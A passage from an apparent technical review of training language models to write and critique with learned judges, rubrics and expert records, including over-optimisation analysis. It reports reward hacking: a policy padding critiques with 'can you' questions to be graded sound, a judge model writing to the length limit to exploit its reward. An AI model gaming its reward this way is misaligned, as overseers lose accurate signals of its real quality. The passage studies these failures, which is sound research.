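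The version that counts only matches towards precision comes closest to relying on the record alone. It penalises any criticism that doesn't match a vetted reference point, even a correct one that earlier reviewers missed, and its F1 score is only two points above those of the imitation rewards. Dropping the check for substantive points did the least harm, probably because every reference point is substantive and the coverage term already rewards matching them.

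The soundness check doesn't have to be very accurate. The full version used a small model trained to reproduce GPT-5.4's soundness verdicts, and its verdicts correlated only 0.41 with GPT-5.4's on papers it hadn't been trained on. The weaker model in the last row had a correlation of about zero, so its verdicts were close to random.

In this method, the record supplies concerns to cover, and another model judges which are true. Most of the concerns also come from a model, since GPT-5.2 wrote 72.8% of the sound and substantive points. A run with only the human-written reference points would show how much the record itself contributes.

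GPT-5.4 also graded the main test, so PaperCritic may have learned GPT-5.4's mistakes and received credit for them. When Ryu and colleagues repeated the grading with Gemini 3.8 Flash, PaperCritic's F1 score was almost the same, at 44.4, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Opus 5 both fell to about 33, so the result doesn't depend on one grader's quirks. But the second grading still used reference points that GPT-5.4 had approved, and two leading models may share some errors.

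The policy seems to have found an easy way to make its points look sound. After reinforcement learning, 71.9% of them contained the words "can you", as in a request for more evidence, compared with none before. Graders classed these points as sound more often than the others, perhaps because a question asserts less that could be false. Complaints about inconsistent notation also became more common, but graders classed these as sound less often. In one, the policy proposed correcting an equation by replacing it with an identical one.

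### Nature papers, code, contracts and stories

The same policy did better than the original Qwen model on kinds of work it had not trained on:

| Material | Measure | Original model | After fine-tuning | PaperCritic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 papers from Nature-family journals | F1 | 22.7 | 26.8 | 58.7 |
| Code changes | F1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| 100 contracts | F1 | 13.8 | 8.9 | 20.1 |
| 100 stories | Main fault found | 78% | 74% | 90% |

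Supervised fine-tuning on good ICLR criticisms made the model worse except on the Nature-family papers, and reinforcement learning more than reversed the loss. Perhaps fine-tuning taught the model what machine-learning reviews look like, while the reward taught it something more general about finding faults. The scores for code and contracts are still low, and Ryu and colleagues compared the model only with its own earlier versions on these tasks.

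The story result is weak evidence of literary judgment. Each story contained a deliberately introduced fault, and the policy succeeded if any of its comments, up to eight, identified the biggest problem. The test didn't penalise bad advice in the other comments. An editor's letter to a novelist could be split into points in the same way, but only some of them would have checkable premises. A model can check whether a character disappears after the second chapter, but it can't check in the same way whether the ending is sentimental.

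### Authors' replies as labels

ICLR authors reply to their reviewers in public, and their replies can be used to label criticisms without using a model to judge which ones are true. If the authors concede a point and promise a change, it was probably a good point. Mun and colleagues applied this idea to about 19,000 ICLR papers. They used GPT-4.1 to match each criticism with the authors' reply and record whether the authors agreed and whether they promised to act, either in a revision or in future work.

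They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on criticisms that met both conditions, then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the better one more likely, without a separate reward model. Some pairs contrasted reviews with more and fewer successful criticisms. Others contrasted a real criticism with a version that GPT-5 mini had rewritten to be vague, inaccurate, rude or otherwise worse.

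Thirteen researchers then assessed feedback on their own papers. They judged 58.1% of the trained model's criticisms valid, compared with 41.5% for the original model and 72.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. The gain in validity over the original model wasn't statistically significant, but the gains in specificity and helpfulness were.

The labels may carry little information. Two members of the team labelled 111 criticisms by hand for whether the authors had accepted the point, and they agreed on 87.4%. But because authors accept nearly everything, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.000. Mun and colleagues prefer a version of kappa that fixes chance agreement at 50%, which gives 0.75. That adjustment is common for lopsided labels, but it hides whether anyone can reliably pick out the few criticisms that authors rejected, which is what matters for training.

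Authors also have reasons to misreport what they think. They reply to raise the reviewer's score, so they have an incentive to accept a request for one more experiment and dispute a criticism that would get the paper rejected. Even in private, authors are poor judges of their reviews. Goldberg and colleagues compared pairs of reviews of the same paper, rated by the same author, that were similar in length and in the ratings other people gave them. On average, authors rated the review that recommended acceptance 1.41 points higher out of 7. Ryu and colleagues cite this unreliability as a reason not to use authors' replies, but they didn't train a model on such labels for comparison.

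*ActReview* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) depends less on the authors' honesty because it treats their reply as a hint about how to fix a problem. GPT-5.4 read each criticism with the authors' reply and rewrote the criticism as a diagnosis and a concrete suggestion, as if the reviewer had proposed the fix. The policy trained on about 40,000 examples and never saw the replies. People audited 500 of the examples and found 84.8% acceptable.

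For reinforcement learning, Ma and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write a separate rubric for each criticism, based partly on mistakes in the policy's earlier attempts. They compared this with simpler rewards:

| Reward | Diagnosis, overall score | Suggestion, overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| One rubric for all criticisms | 60.7 | 61.0 |
| GPT-5.4's opinion, no rubric | 65.1 | 68.7 |
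| Separate rubric for each criticism | 69.3 | 73.4 |

A general rubric had almost no effect, presumably because it can't specify which experiment or passage matters in a particular paper. GPT-5.4 wrote the training data and the rubrics, supplied most of the rewards and graded this comparison, so the scores probably overstate the method's benefit. Human evaluators favored the method less strongly. They preferred the policy's suggestions to GPT-5.1's in 56.8% of comparisons, counting ties as half, but rated the two about equal on the technical accuracy of their diagnoses. In a separate check on newer papers, 28% of the policy's outputs contained a technical error, which was no worse than the other systems tested.

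Ma and colleagues built their test from weaknesses that authors could resolve, and left out unfixable flaws and disputes about novelty. A policy can learn from replies how to help an author improve a paper, but replies are a poor guide to whether the paper should be published.

### A judge for reviews

A trainer can also pay people to rate criticisms and train a judge on the ratings. Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation*, used human ratings of whether review comments were actionable, specific about which part of the paper they addressed, backed by evidence and helpful. They trained a 7-billion-parameter judge called SciRM with GRPO, rewarding it mainly for giving the same rating as the human. SciRM matched the human rating 71% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2 and 49% for the same model before training.

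In early training runs, the judge exploited its own reward. It tended to write responses that dealt only with the scoring criteria, and it sometimes kept writing until it reached the length limit. Şahinuç and colleagues added a penalty for very short and very long answers.

They also trained a second version to reconsider its first verdict, and tested both versions on a new task, deciding whether two summaries agreed about a paper's novelty. Accuracy rose from 61% to 74%. They attribute the gain to better reasoning, but 56 of the 76 pairs agreed, so a judge that always answered "agree" would also score 74%.

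SciRM rates whether a comment is useful, not whether it is true. A comment can be specific and easy to act on even if it requests an experiment the paper already includes. A trainer who used SciRM as a reward would therefore still need something like PaperCritic's soundness check. Şahinuç and colleagues leave training a writer against their judge to future work.

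## Turning expert edits and expert writing into a reward

Experts show their judgment in what they edit and publish, as well as in written reviews. A trainer can treat an edit as a preference for the new version over the old, and a published paper or prize-winning novel as an example for the model to match. Both signals can mislead, because editors also change sentences to suit house style, and journals publish important papers that are badly written.

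### Edits as preferences

The original and edited versions of a paragraph share a topic, a plot and many of their words, so a judge can't choose between them by subject. Ordinary preference labels also force an annotator to choose between two outputs even if both are bad, whereas an editor can write something better than either.

*Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) introduced LAMP (Language model Authored, Manually Polished), a collection of such pairs. Language models wrote paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction, and students on postgraduate creative writing courses edited them, removing faults such as clichés, ornate phrasing and unnecessary explanation. LAMP has 1,282 pairs, with about eight edits per paragraph and a score out of 10 for each version.

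In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used 1,000 of these pairs to train judges called Writing Quality Reward Models. Each pair supplied four training examples: the comparison in both orders, so that position did not reveal the answer, and each paragraph separately with its score. They tested the judges on 4,729 comparisons from five datasets. The table shows how often three systems picked the preferred text: their best judge, Pangram's AI detector, and GPT-4o without special training.

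| Test set | What it compares | Trained judge | AI detector | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and AI text | 99.8% | 100.0% | 7.5% |
| Art or Artifice | AI stories with human or other AI stories | 80.6% | 72.6% | 56.2% |
| LAMP test pairs | AI text, some of it edited by experts | 72.6% | 56.5% | 37.8% |
| Style Mimic | Two human texts | 67.3% | 47.3% | 47.7% |
| LM Arena | Two AI texts, judged by the public | 51.0% | 48.4% | 55.4% |
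| Average | | 74.3% | 65.0% | 40.9% |

The detector was not trained to judge writing quality, yet it came second, only nine points behind the trained judge. It was right on every pair in Synthetic Mirror, so the preferred text there must always have been the human one. Without that dataset, the averages fall to 67.9% for the trained judge and 56.2% for the detector.

GPT-4o's 7.5% means it preferred the AI text in more than nine out of ten of those pairs. Chakrabarty and colleagues also print a case in which a model preferred its own version of a restaurant scene to the one by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux, partly for its "emotional depth".

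OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from early 2025, matched or beat the trained judge on Art or Artifice, Style Mimic and LM Arena. The trained judge's advantage came entirely from Synthetic Mirror, which a detector can solve, and from the LAMP test pairs, which resemble its training data.

Explanations helped in this experiment, unlike in LitBench. Chakrabarty and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write reasons for each preference, modelled on a few examples by professional writers. A 70-billion-parameter Llama judge averaged 57.6% when trained on comparisons alone, 70.2% when the reasons were part of its training input, and 67.3% when it learned to write the reasons itself.

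The blind test with professional writers is better evidence. Chakrabarty and colleagues took 100 drafts by GPT-4o and Llama and had a model trained on LAMP's edits produce 20 revisions of each. They discarded revisions that the judge scored below the draft. For each draft, three writers from a group of nine then ranked the draft, a random remaining revision, and the revision the judge scored highest, without knowing the origin of each.

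The judge's choice had an average rank of 1.58, the random revision 2.09 and the draft 2.26. Most of the improvement over the draft therefore came from the judge's selection rather than from revision itself. AI models wrote all three versions, so the judge could not have succeeded just by distinguishing human text from AI text.

Overall, the writers and the judge agreed on 66% of comparisons. When two versions were within half a point of each other on the judge's ten-point scale, an individual writer preferred the higher-scoring one only 55% of the time. When the versions were more than three points apart, that figure rose to 80%. The low agreement on close scores is a problem for GRPO, which can give half-point differences as much influence as three-point ones.

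A judge trained on repaired AI paragraphs also has no examples of excellent writing, so Chakrabarty and colleagues added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 that creative writing students had published in literary magazines, each scored 7.5. They based these scores on the writers' credentials instead of rating each paragraph, so the judge was trained to give even a weak paragraph by an award-winning author a 10.

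The retrained judge gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9 and language models between 4.8 and 6.6 when the models had only a short description of the content. The gap could arise because the authors wrote better and the judge recognized it, or because the judge had learned to give human text high scores.

### Turning expert answers into a rubric

A trainer can list what makes each expert text good and reward the policy for meeting those criteria in its own way, instead of fine-tuning it to imitate the text. Gunjal and colleagues did this for medical and scientific questions. For each question, a strong language model used a reference answer to write a rubric, typically with seven or eight criteria. During training, another model checked each of the policy's answers against the rubric.

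The simplest version of the reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis (blood that is too acidic) in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of chemical quantity) for full correction. The reference answer recommends starting with only about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous.

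The table applies the resulting rubric to two invented answers. Answer A applies the formula correctly and recommends all 780 mEq, with no warning. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but omits the calculation and the patient's details.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
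| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then adjusts for safety | 0.7 | Not met | Not met |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | Not met | Not met |
| Avoids giving the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | Not met | Met |
| Total | 5.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

Answer A scores 1.7 / 5.3, or 0.32, and answer B scores 0.49. The ranking is right, but answer A earns nearly a third of the possible reward even though it recommends five times the safe dose. If the other answers in its GRPO group scored lower, training would make answer A more likely. A trainer can prevent this by giving zero to any answer that fails a critical criterion, much as the developers of Step 3.5 Flash did for made-up citations.

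Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark out of 10, which lets it treat a fatal error as fatal. They compared several ways of training the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and tested it on 1,000 clinical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by doctors:

| Training signal | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
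| Judge's mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Doctors' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Expert answers were more useful as the basis for a rubric than as text to imitate. A model given a good answer also wrote rubrics about as useful as the doctors' own, which would save much expert time.

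HealthBench scores answers by rubric, which favours policies trained on rubrics, and the same small model was the judge in both training and the test. But training on science rubrics also improved results on multiple-choice science questions, which aren't scored by rubric and so don't give those policies the same advantage. In medicine and science, much of a good answer consists of facts, so a checklist suits these fields better than it suits short stories.

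### When a rubric makes the judge worse

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that a careless rubric can be worse than none. The study used 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. GPT-4o picked the better answer 55.6% of the time without a rubric, but only 42.9% of the time with a rubric it had written from the question alone. On a separate set of 10,200 human preferences between chatbot answers, such rubrics lowered its accuracy from 67.1% to 55.2%.

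An accuracy of 42.9% is too far below 50% to be due to chance. Some criteria evidently favoured the worse answer. Others may have been so general that both answers met them. That would produce a tie, which counts as a failure if the test requires a winner.

Overlapping criteria are a less obvious problem. Shen and colleagues derive an upper limit on the judge's error rate, which falls as this ratio rises:

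(combined tendency of the criteria to favour the better answer)² / variance of their combined error

Suppose a rubric has m equally weighted and equally informative criteria, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The ratio is then m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) times its value for one criterion. If the criteria are independent, 20 of them multiply the ratio by 20. If ρ is 0.5, 20 criteria multiply it by only 1.9, so they give a judge less information than two independent criteria would. Reviewers who talk to each other before scoring cause the same loss.

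Shen and colleagues improve a rubric in several steps:

1. A model proposes criteria after reading the question and eight sample answers.
2. If more than two of the samples meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones.
3. A filter removes any criterion that favours an answer by a weak model (Llama3-8B) over one by a stronger model (GPT-4o).
4. Another filter removes criteria that largely repeat existing ones.
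5. After 15 rejected proposals the process stops, and a formula reduces the weight of criteria that tend to agree.

The typical rubric grew from about seven criteria to 20, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 73.3% on JudgeBench and 73.7% on the human preferences. Much of the gain on JudgeBench came from writing the rubric with sample answers available, since GPT-4o already reached 66.8% with an unrefined rubric written that way.

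Step 3 assumes that the stronger model gives the better answer, which is reasonable for mathematics but risky for prose. If stronger models share a bad habit, such as explaining every metaphor, the filter could remove a criterion that penalises it. For writing, the trainer needs a better source of good examples than another model.

### Making expert writing win

Li and colleagues at Meta used published human writing instead. Their method, reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics (RL-XAR), starts from their finding that leading models usually choose a machine-written section of a paper over the published original. The models judged each pair in both orders, and the machine-written sections had to be roughly as long as the originals, so neither position nor length explains the result.

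Ordinary rubrics made the problem worse. When GPT-5.6 wrote criteria for each paper and a judge applied them, the machine-written section won every time. The criteria listed claims and results that the section should mention, so a model could score well by covering the whole paper in the introduction. The human authors lost marks for details they had deliberately left for later sections.

Li and colleagues then changed the instructions for writing rubrics until the human sections outscored the model's replacements. In each round, a model called Muse Spark 1.1 wrote a rubric for each paper and scored both the human section and the replacement it had written. Another model, Kimi-K2.6, read a summary of the scores and the reasons for them, but not the sections themselves. It then rewrote the instructions to widen the gap in favour of the humans "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells".

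They used eight papers to develop the instructions and five others to check them. On those five, the judge first scored the human sections 4.2 points below the machine-written ones on a 10-point scale, and in the best round it scored them 2.76 points above. The average score for human sections rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while the average for machine-written ones fell from 7.6 to 2.7, so the change came mostly from lower scores for the machine-written sections.

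The revised instructions give the most weight to keeping each section within its proper scope. A related-work section must not mention the authors' own method, and an abstract must not give exact results. One violation should limit the score on that criterion to 5. These rules are debatable, since many readers want exact results in an abstract, and the abstracts by Chakrabarty, Gunjal and Shen and their colleagues all give them.

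Next, Li and colleagues trained a policy, Qwen3.5-27B, against the rubrics with GRPO, using 561 computer science papers. After the first round of training they developed a second set of rubrics to expose the policy's remaining faults, trained again, and then developed a third set for testing only. GPT-5.6, which had not been the judge in training, scored the results on a scale where the human originals get 10:

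| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Policy after one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Policy after two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

The first round raised the policy well above the human level on the rubrics it was trained on, but its score on the second set fell sharply and its score on the third didn't change. The second round did better, raising the policy's score on the third set, which it had never trained against, from 8.4 to 9.6. That matched Claude Opus 5.5, a far stronger model in general.

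For stories, the policy read about 2,500 words of an old novel and wrote the next 300. The rubrics came from novels by Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer winners. One round of training raised the policy's score from 2.8 to 8.2. The best of the leading models scored 6.8, though only the policy had trained against these rubrics.

Wikipedia sections improved much less, from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. Li and colleagues suspect that the judge used in training was too weak to distinguish good sections from bad ones. The policy also had to write from a title and a heading with no sources, so it may have lacked the necessary information.

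The choice of judge matters. When Qwen3.5-27B itself applied the learned story rubrics, it scored the machine-written continuations above the human ones. A rubric lists what to look for, but the judge still has to recognise disciplined selection or a fresh image.

Members of the team also compared the trained and untrained policies without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained policy 16 times to 2 on sections from their own papers, and 19 times to 1 on stories. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced the work by claiming that "we've solved the AI slop problem". The 38 judgments are far too lopsided to be chance, but they show only that people who had designed the training thought it improved one mid-sized model. Nobody compared the policy's writing with the human originals in these tests.

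### Quality or human authorship

RL-XAR rewards whatever separates expert writing from a model's. Expert writing is better, but human authors may also use more dashes, vary their sentence lengths more or make occasional mistakes. A rubric that rewarded these habits would favor human text as reliably as one that rewarded good writing, and a policy trained on it would learn to pass as human without writing any better.

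To test whether the learned rubrics only detect human authorship, Li and colleagues divided human papers into three groups by writing quality. The best-written papers outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points, the middle group by 0.95 and the worst by 0.37. If the rubrics detected only human authorship, all three groups would have had about the same lead, so the rubrics must also measure something else.

However, Muse Spark 1.1 judged which papers were well written. It had also applied the rubrics during their development, and the 13 papers used to develop and check them were the ones it rated highest out of 400. The test therefore shows that the rubrics agree with Muse Spark's ratings of human writing, which may differ from an editor's. Even the worst human papers beat GPT-5.6's sections, perhaps because they were better, or perhaps because human text gets a small bonus whatever its quality.

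A different doubt about the second set of rubrics is whether they measure quality in general. They were meant to score human writing above the policy as it stood after one round, and they did. But eight of the ten models in the final comparison, including the policy before any training, scored higher on them than the human originals. Either nearly all of these models already write better sections than the humans did or, more probably, the rubrics mostly describe the faults that one policy had at one stage of training.

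The policy didn't learn to imitate the surface of human prose, at least for stories. Training raised its average sentence length from 13 words to 27, while the human passages averaged 17. Semicolons went from far too rare to too common. This counts against the idea that the rubrics reward only human habits, but it isn't reassuring, because an editor would probably notice that the sentences had doubled in length.

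To correct this, Li and colleagues multiplied the rubric score by a measure of how closely 12 features, such as sentence length and comma frequency, matched the human passage. Average sentence length fell to about 20 words, and the rubric score stayed at 8.2. The added reward trains the model to reproduce surface features of human writing. This may help prevent odd prose, but a close match on these features isn't evidence that the model writes as well as the human author.

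The same question applies to judges trained on edits. Chakrabarty and colleagues applied the experts' edits to a paragraph one at a time and found that each raised the judge's median score by about 0.2. Each edit presumably improved the paragraph, but it also replaced some of the AI's words with a person's, so a detector of human authorship could have given the same result.

A better test would use pairs for which quality and authorship predict different choices, with blind editors deciding beforehand which text is better:

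| Pair | A judge of quality | A detector of human authorship |
|---|---|---|
| Strong human text and weak human text | Picks the strong one | Has no preference |
| Strong AI text and weak human text | Picks the AI text | Picks the human text |
| Strong AI text and weak AI text | Picks the strong one | Has no preference |
| An AI text before and after a program changes its punctuation to match human averages | Has little preference | Picks the altered version |

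The existing results cover part of this table. The Writing Quality Reward Model chose the better of two human texts 67.3% of the time, and the nine writers usually agreed with its choices among AI texts, so it has learned something about quality. Pairs in which the AI text is better are the most informative, because a model that only rewards human authorship would choose the wrong text. Neither team reports results for these pairs separately.

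Some suitable pairs already exist for research papers. ICLR authors can revise a paper after reading the reviews, so a trainer could collect sections that reviewers called unclear, along with the rewritten versions. If the papers predate ChatGPT, people almost certainly wrote both versions. If editors who don't know which version is which prefer the rewrites, but the judge scores both about the same, the judge has probably learned to recognise human writing without learning what the authors were trying to improve.

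## Training a model against the learned judge

A judge that ranks human writing well can still fail as a reward, because a policy trained against it learns to repeat any mistake that raises its score.

### Selection with an imperfect judge

The simplest way to use a judge is best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes n stories on a topic and the judge picks the one it scores highest. If the judge's scores and the stories' real quality were both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5, the judge would put two-thirds of pairs in the right order, about the same share as a single journal referee does.

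On average, the highest-scoring of 16 stories is 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on the judge's scale. With a correlation of 0.5 between score and quality, its expected quality is 0.5 × 1.77, or 0.88 standard deviations above the mean. The judge's score also depends on things unrelated to quality, and on those the story is expected to be √(1 − 0.5²) × 1.77, or 1.53 standard deviations above the mean.

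| Stories to choose from | Judge's score | Quality | Everything else the judge responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1.03 | +0.51 | +0.89 |
| 16 | +1.77 | +0.88 | +1.53 |
| 100 | +2.51 | +1.25 | +2.17 |
| 10,000 | +3.85 | +1.93 | +3.34 |

The chosen story is better than average, but it is even further from average in whatever misled the judge. This does no harm if the judge's errors are random, but if the judge overrates ornate prose, the chosen stories will be ornate. The difference matters more when training with GRPO, which repeats the comparison over thousands of topics. Random errors mostly cancel, while a feature that raises the score on every topic is reinforced every time. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, and uses "reward hacking" for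 training that increases the bias component.

A correlation measured on a magazine's submissions also overstates how well the judge can rank one policy's stories. In this example, the judge's errors have three times the variance of quality. If the standard deviation of quality among one policy's stories on one topic is half that of the submissions, and the judge's errors stay the same size, the correlation drops to 0.28. Choosing the judge's pick of 16 stories then improves quality by only 0.24 of the submissions' standard deviation.

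Still, under this model more selection always improves quality, though by less and less. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that the model therefore can't explain their results, in which quality eventually fell.

### Over-optimisation

Measuring the fall directly would have required a huge number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the "gold" standard of quality. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimised policies against the small models and checked the results with the large one. The small models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell.

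They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how far the policy's choice of outputs has moved from where it started. For best-of-n selection it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 16 gives about 1.8. If d is the square root of the divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β log d)

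Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly that improvement slows and reverses as d grows. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, best-of-n selection gives its largest gain, 1.25, at d = 2.5 and no gain at d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

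They attribute the fall to optimisation moving the policy's outputs away from anything in the judge's training data, which weakens the link between score and quality. If longer answers were nearly always better in the training data, the judge may learn that longer is better at any length. The policy then writes longer and longer answers, well past the point where length helps. A magazine's archive also lacks examples of the unusual outputs that optimisation produces.

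*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods such as DPO. Correcting for length, a known bias, did not remove the problem and may have made it worse. Gao and colleagues also tried penalizing the policy for drifting from its starting point. In their experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early and gave no better quality for the same amount of drift.

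More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived how much gain a fixed set of comparisons can support. If a judge learns from M comparisons and the policy may drift by a divergence of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

Once K passes log M, the comparisons contain no more information for the policy to use, and further optimisation only adds risk. Increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to 100,000 raises log M from 6.9 to 11.5. A trainer could then usefully choose from about 100 times as many candidates, but the maximum gain would rise by only about 29%.

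Aouad and colleagues tested this with judges trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest judge, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, but log M without the square root explained 99.0%. The labels came from another reward model that also served as the standard of quality, so they had no bias relative to that standard. Professionals' recorded verdicts do share biases, which collecting more verdicts doesn't remove, so the best achievable gain from training on them is probably lower.

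This suggests a rough way to plan when to stop. A trainer can train a judge on a tenth of the record, find by experiment how far the model can diverge before that judge becomes unreliable, and allow about 2.3 more units of divergence (the natural logarithm of 10) for a judge trained on the whole record. The figure is only a starting guess, and it doesn't carry over from best-of-n selection to reinforcement learning, which Gao and colleagues found to use far more divergence for the same improvement.

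### Errors among the best outputs

Two judges with the same accuracy can have opposite effects in training. Suppose judge A ranks the better half of a policy's stories in reverse order, judge B does the same with the worse half, and both judges rank every other pair correctly. Each judge is right on 75% of random pairs, because it is wrong only when both stories come from the half it reverses.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, analyse this kind of error. Training with a penalty for drift tends towards a policy that multiplies each output's original probability by e^(score/τ), where a smaller τ means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation. Applying their formula to the two judges gives the average rank of the trained policy's stories among those it wrote before training, where 100% is the best:

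| Optimisation | Judge A (top half reversed) | Judge B (bottom half reversed) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Moderate (τ = 0.2) | 63% | 79% |
| Strong (τ = 0.05) | 55% | 95% |
| Unlimited | 50% | 100% |

With judge A, the policy improves for a while and then goes back to writing average stories. This is also over-optimisation, although every story stays within the range the judge has seen. Judge B's errors hardly matter, because the policy soon stops writing the stories that judge B misjudges.

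Zhang and colleagues found this weakness in real rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each question, and the rubric scores matched the model's direct preferences on 66.2% of pairs of weaker answers but only 40.3% of pairs of stronger ones. The researchers counted ties as errors, so the second figure is probably low because many good answers met all the same criteria, not because the rubrics scored the worse answer higher.

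To improve a rubric, the researchers showed a model the two highest-scoring answers, asked what distinguished them, and added the distinction to the criteria. Using four pairs of strong answers raised agreement on stronger answers to 49.2%. On medical questions, the trained policy's win rate against a fixed rival model rose from 21.7% with the original rubrics to 31.4% with the refined ones, and to 34.4% when the strong answers came from a wider range of models. Over-optimisation also began later. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged these comparisons, but scores on HealthBench, which uses doctors' criteria, also improved.

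The professional record is least reliable for comparing excellent works, as the NeurIPS spotlights and the Booker Prize showed. A magazine's archive contains thousands of rejections of weak stories but few comparisons between excellent ones. A trainer with a small budget for new verdicts would do well to ask editors which of two very good stories is better, and why.

### Scientific Thinker and tournament rewards

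Tong and colleagues trained a policy called Scientific Thinker using Scientific Judge, a model that had learned to predict citations, as the reward. The policy reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and proposes a follow-up, also as a title and abstract.

Their judge compares papers rather than scoring them, so they had it compare every pair of ideas in each GRPO group. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. In a group of four, for example, an idea that wins two of its three comparisons gets a reward of 0.67. This method doesn't require a scoring scale, but the number of comparisons grows quickly, from 6 for a group of four to 28 for eight and 120 for 16. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as with one that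 scored each output separately.

After training, the larger of two versions of Scientific Thinker beat the model it started from in 81.5% of comparisons on 200 test papers. When Tong and colleagues used the same small judge without its citation training, the win rate was 73.0%, so the citation training added 8.5 points. On 200 papers published after the training period, the win rates were 83.0% and 70.5%. The 8.5-point gap is only about twice its standard error, but the 12.5-point gap on the later papers makes chance an unlikely explanation.

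Most of the improvement didn't need the record. The policy trained against an untrained judge won 73.0% of the time, where two equal models would each win 50%. It may have learned to write fuller and better-organised abstracts, which almost any judge would prefer.

GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro decided these comparisons by majority vote. They may share some of the judge's preferences, such as one for ideas that sound broad and important. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the ideas. The results therefore show that the policy learned to write proposals that language models rate as promising, and that training the judge on citations helped.

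Another drawback of a tournament within the group is that the average reward is always one half, however good the ideas are, so the average doesn't show whether the policy is improving. *Tournament Style RL* avoids this by comparing each output with a fixed, ranked set of reference answers that covers a range of quality. The reward is the share of references the output beats. The method outperformed existing ones on four subjective tasks, and people also preferred its outputs in blind comparisons.

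The professional record is a natural source of such references. A magazine could supply ten stories, ranging from a routine rejection to a prize-winner. Once the policy's stories beat all ten every time, their rewards are all equal and GRPO provides no training signal. The trainer then needs better references or a judge that can compare the policy's best stories with each other.

### What fresh judgments add

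Ye and Benton measured how much a trainer gains by asking an expert to assess the policy's new outputs during training. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the expert on short stories, written by Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so on research plans, written by Claude Haiku 4.5. Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. Ye and Benton took these as the largest possible gains and calculated what share of them cheaper judges could recover:

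| Judge used as the reward | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own model, given the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
| The same model with rubrics based on the expert's assessments | up to 35% | about 35% |
| The same model fine-tuned on a modest number of fresh assessments | about 80% | 100% |
| The same model fine-tuned on more fresh assessments | 100% | 100% |

For stories, 8% of the possible gain is only about three points. Even that overstates what the weak judge can achieve alone, because Ye and Benton consulted the expert every 50 to 100 steps to find the point before quality fell. A trainer who looked only at the weak judge's scores would have continued past that point, because those scores were still rising.

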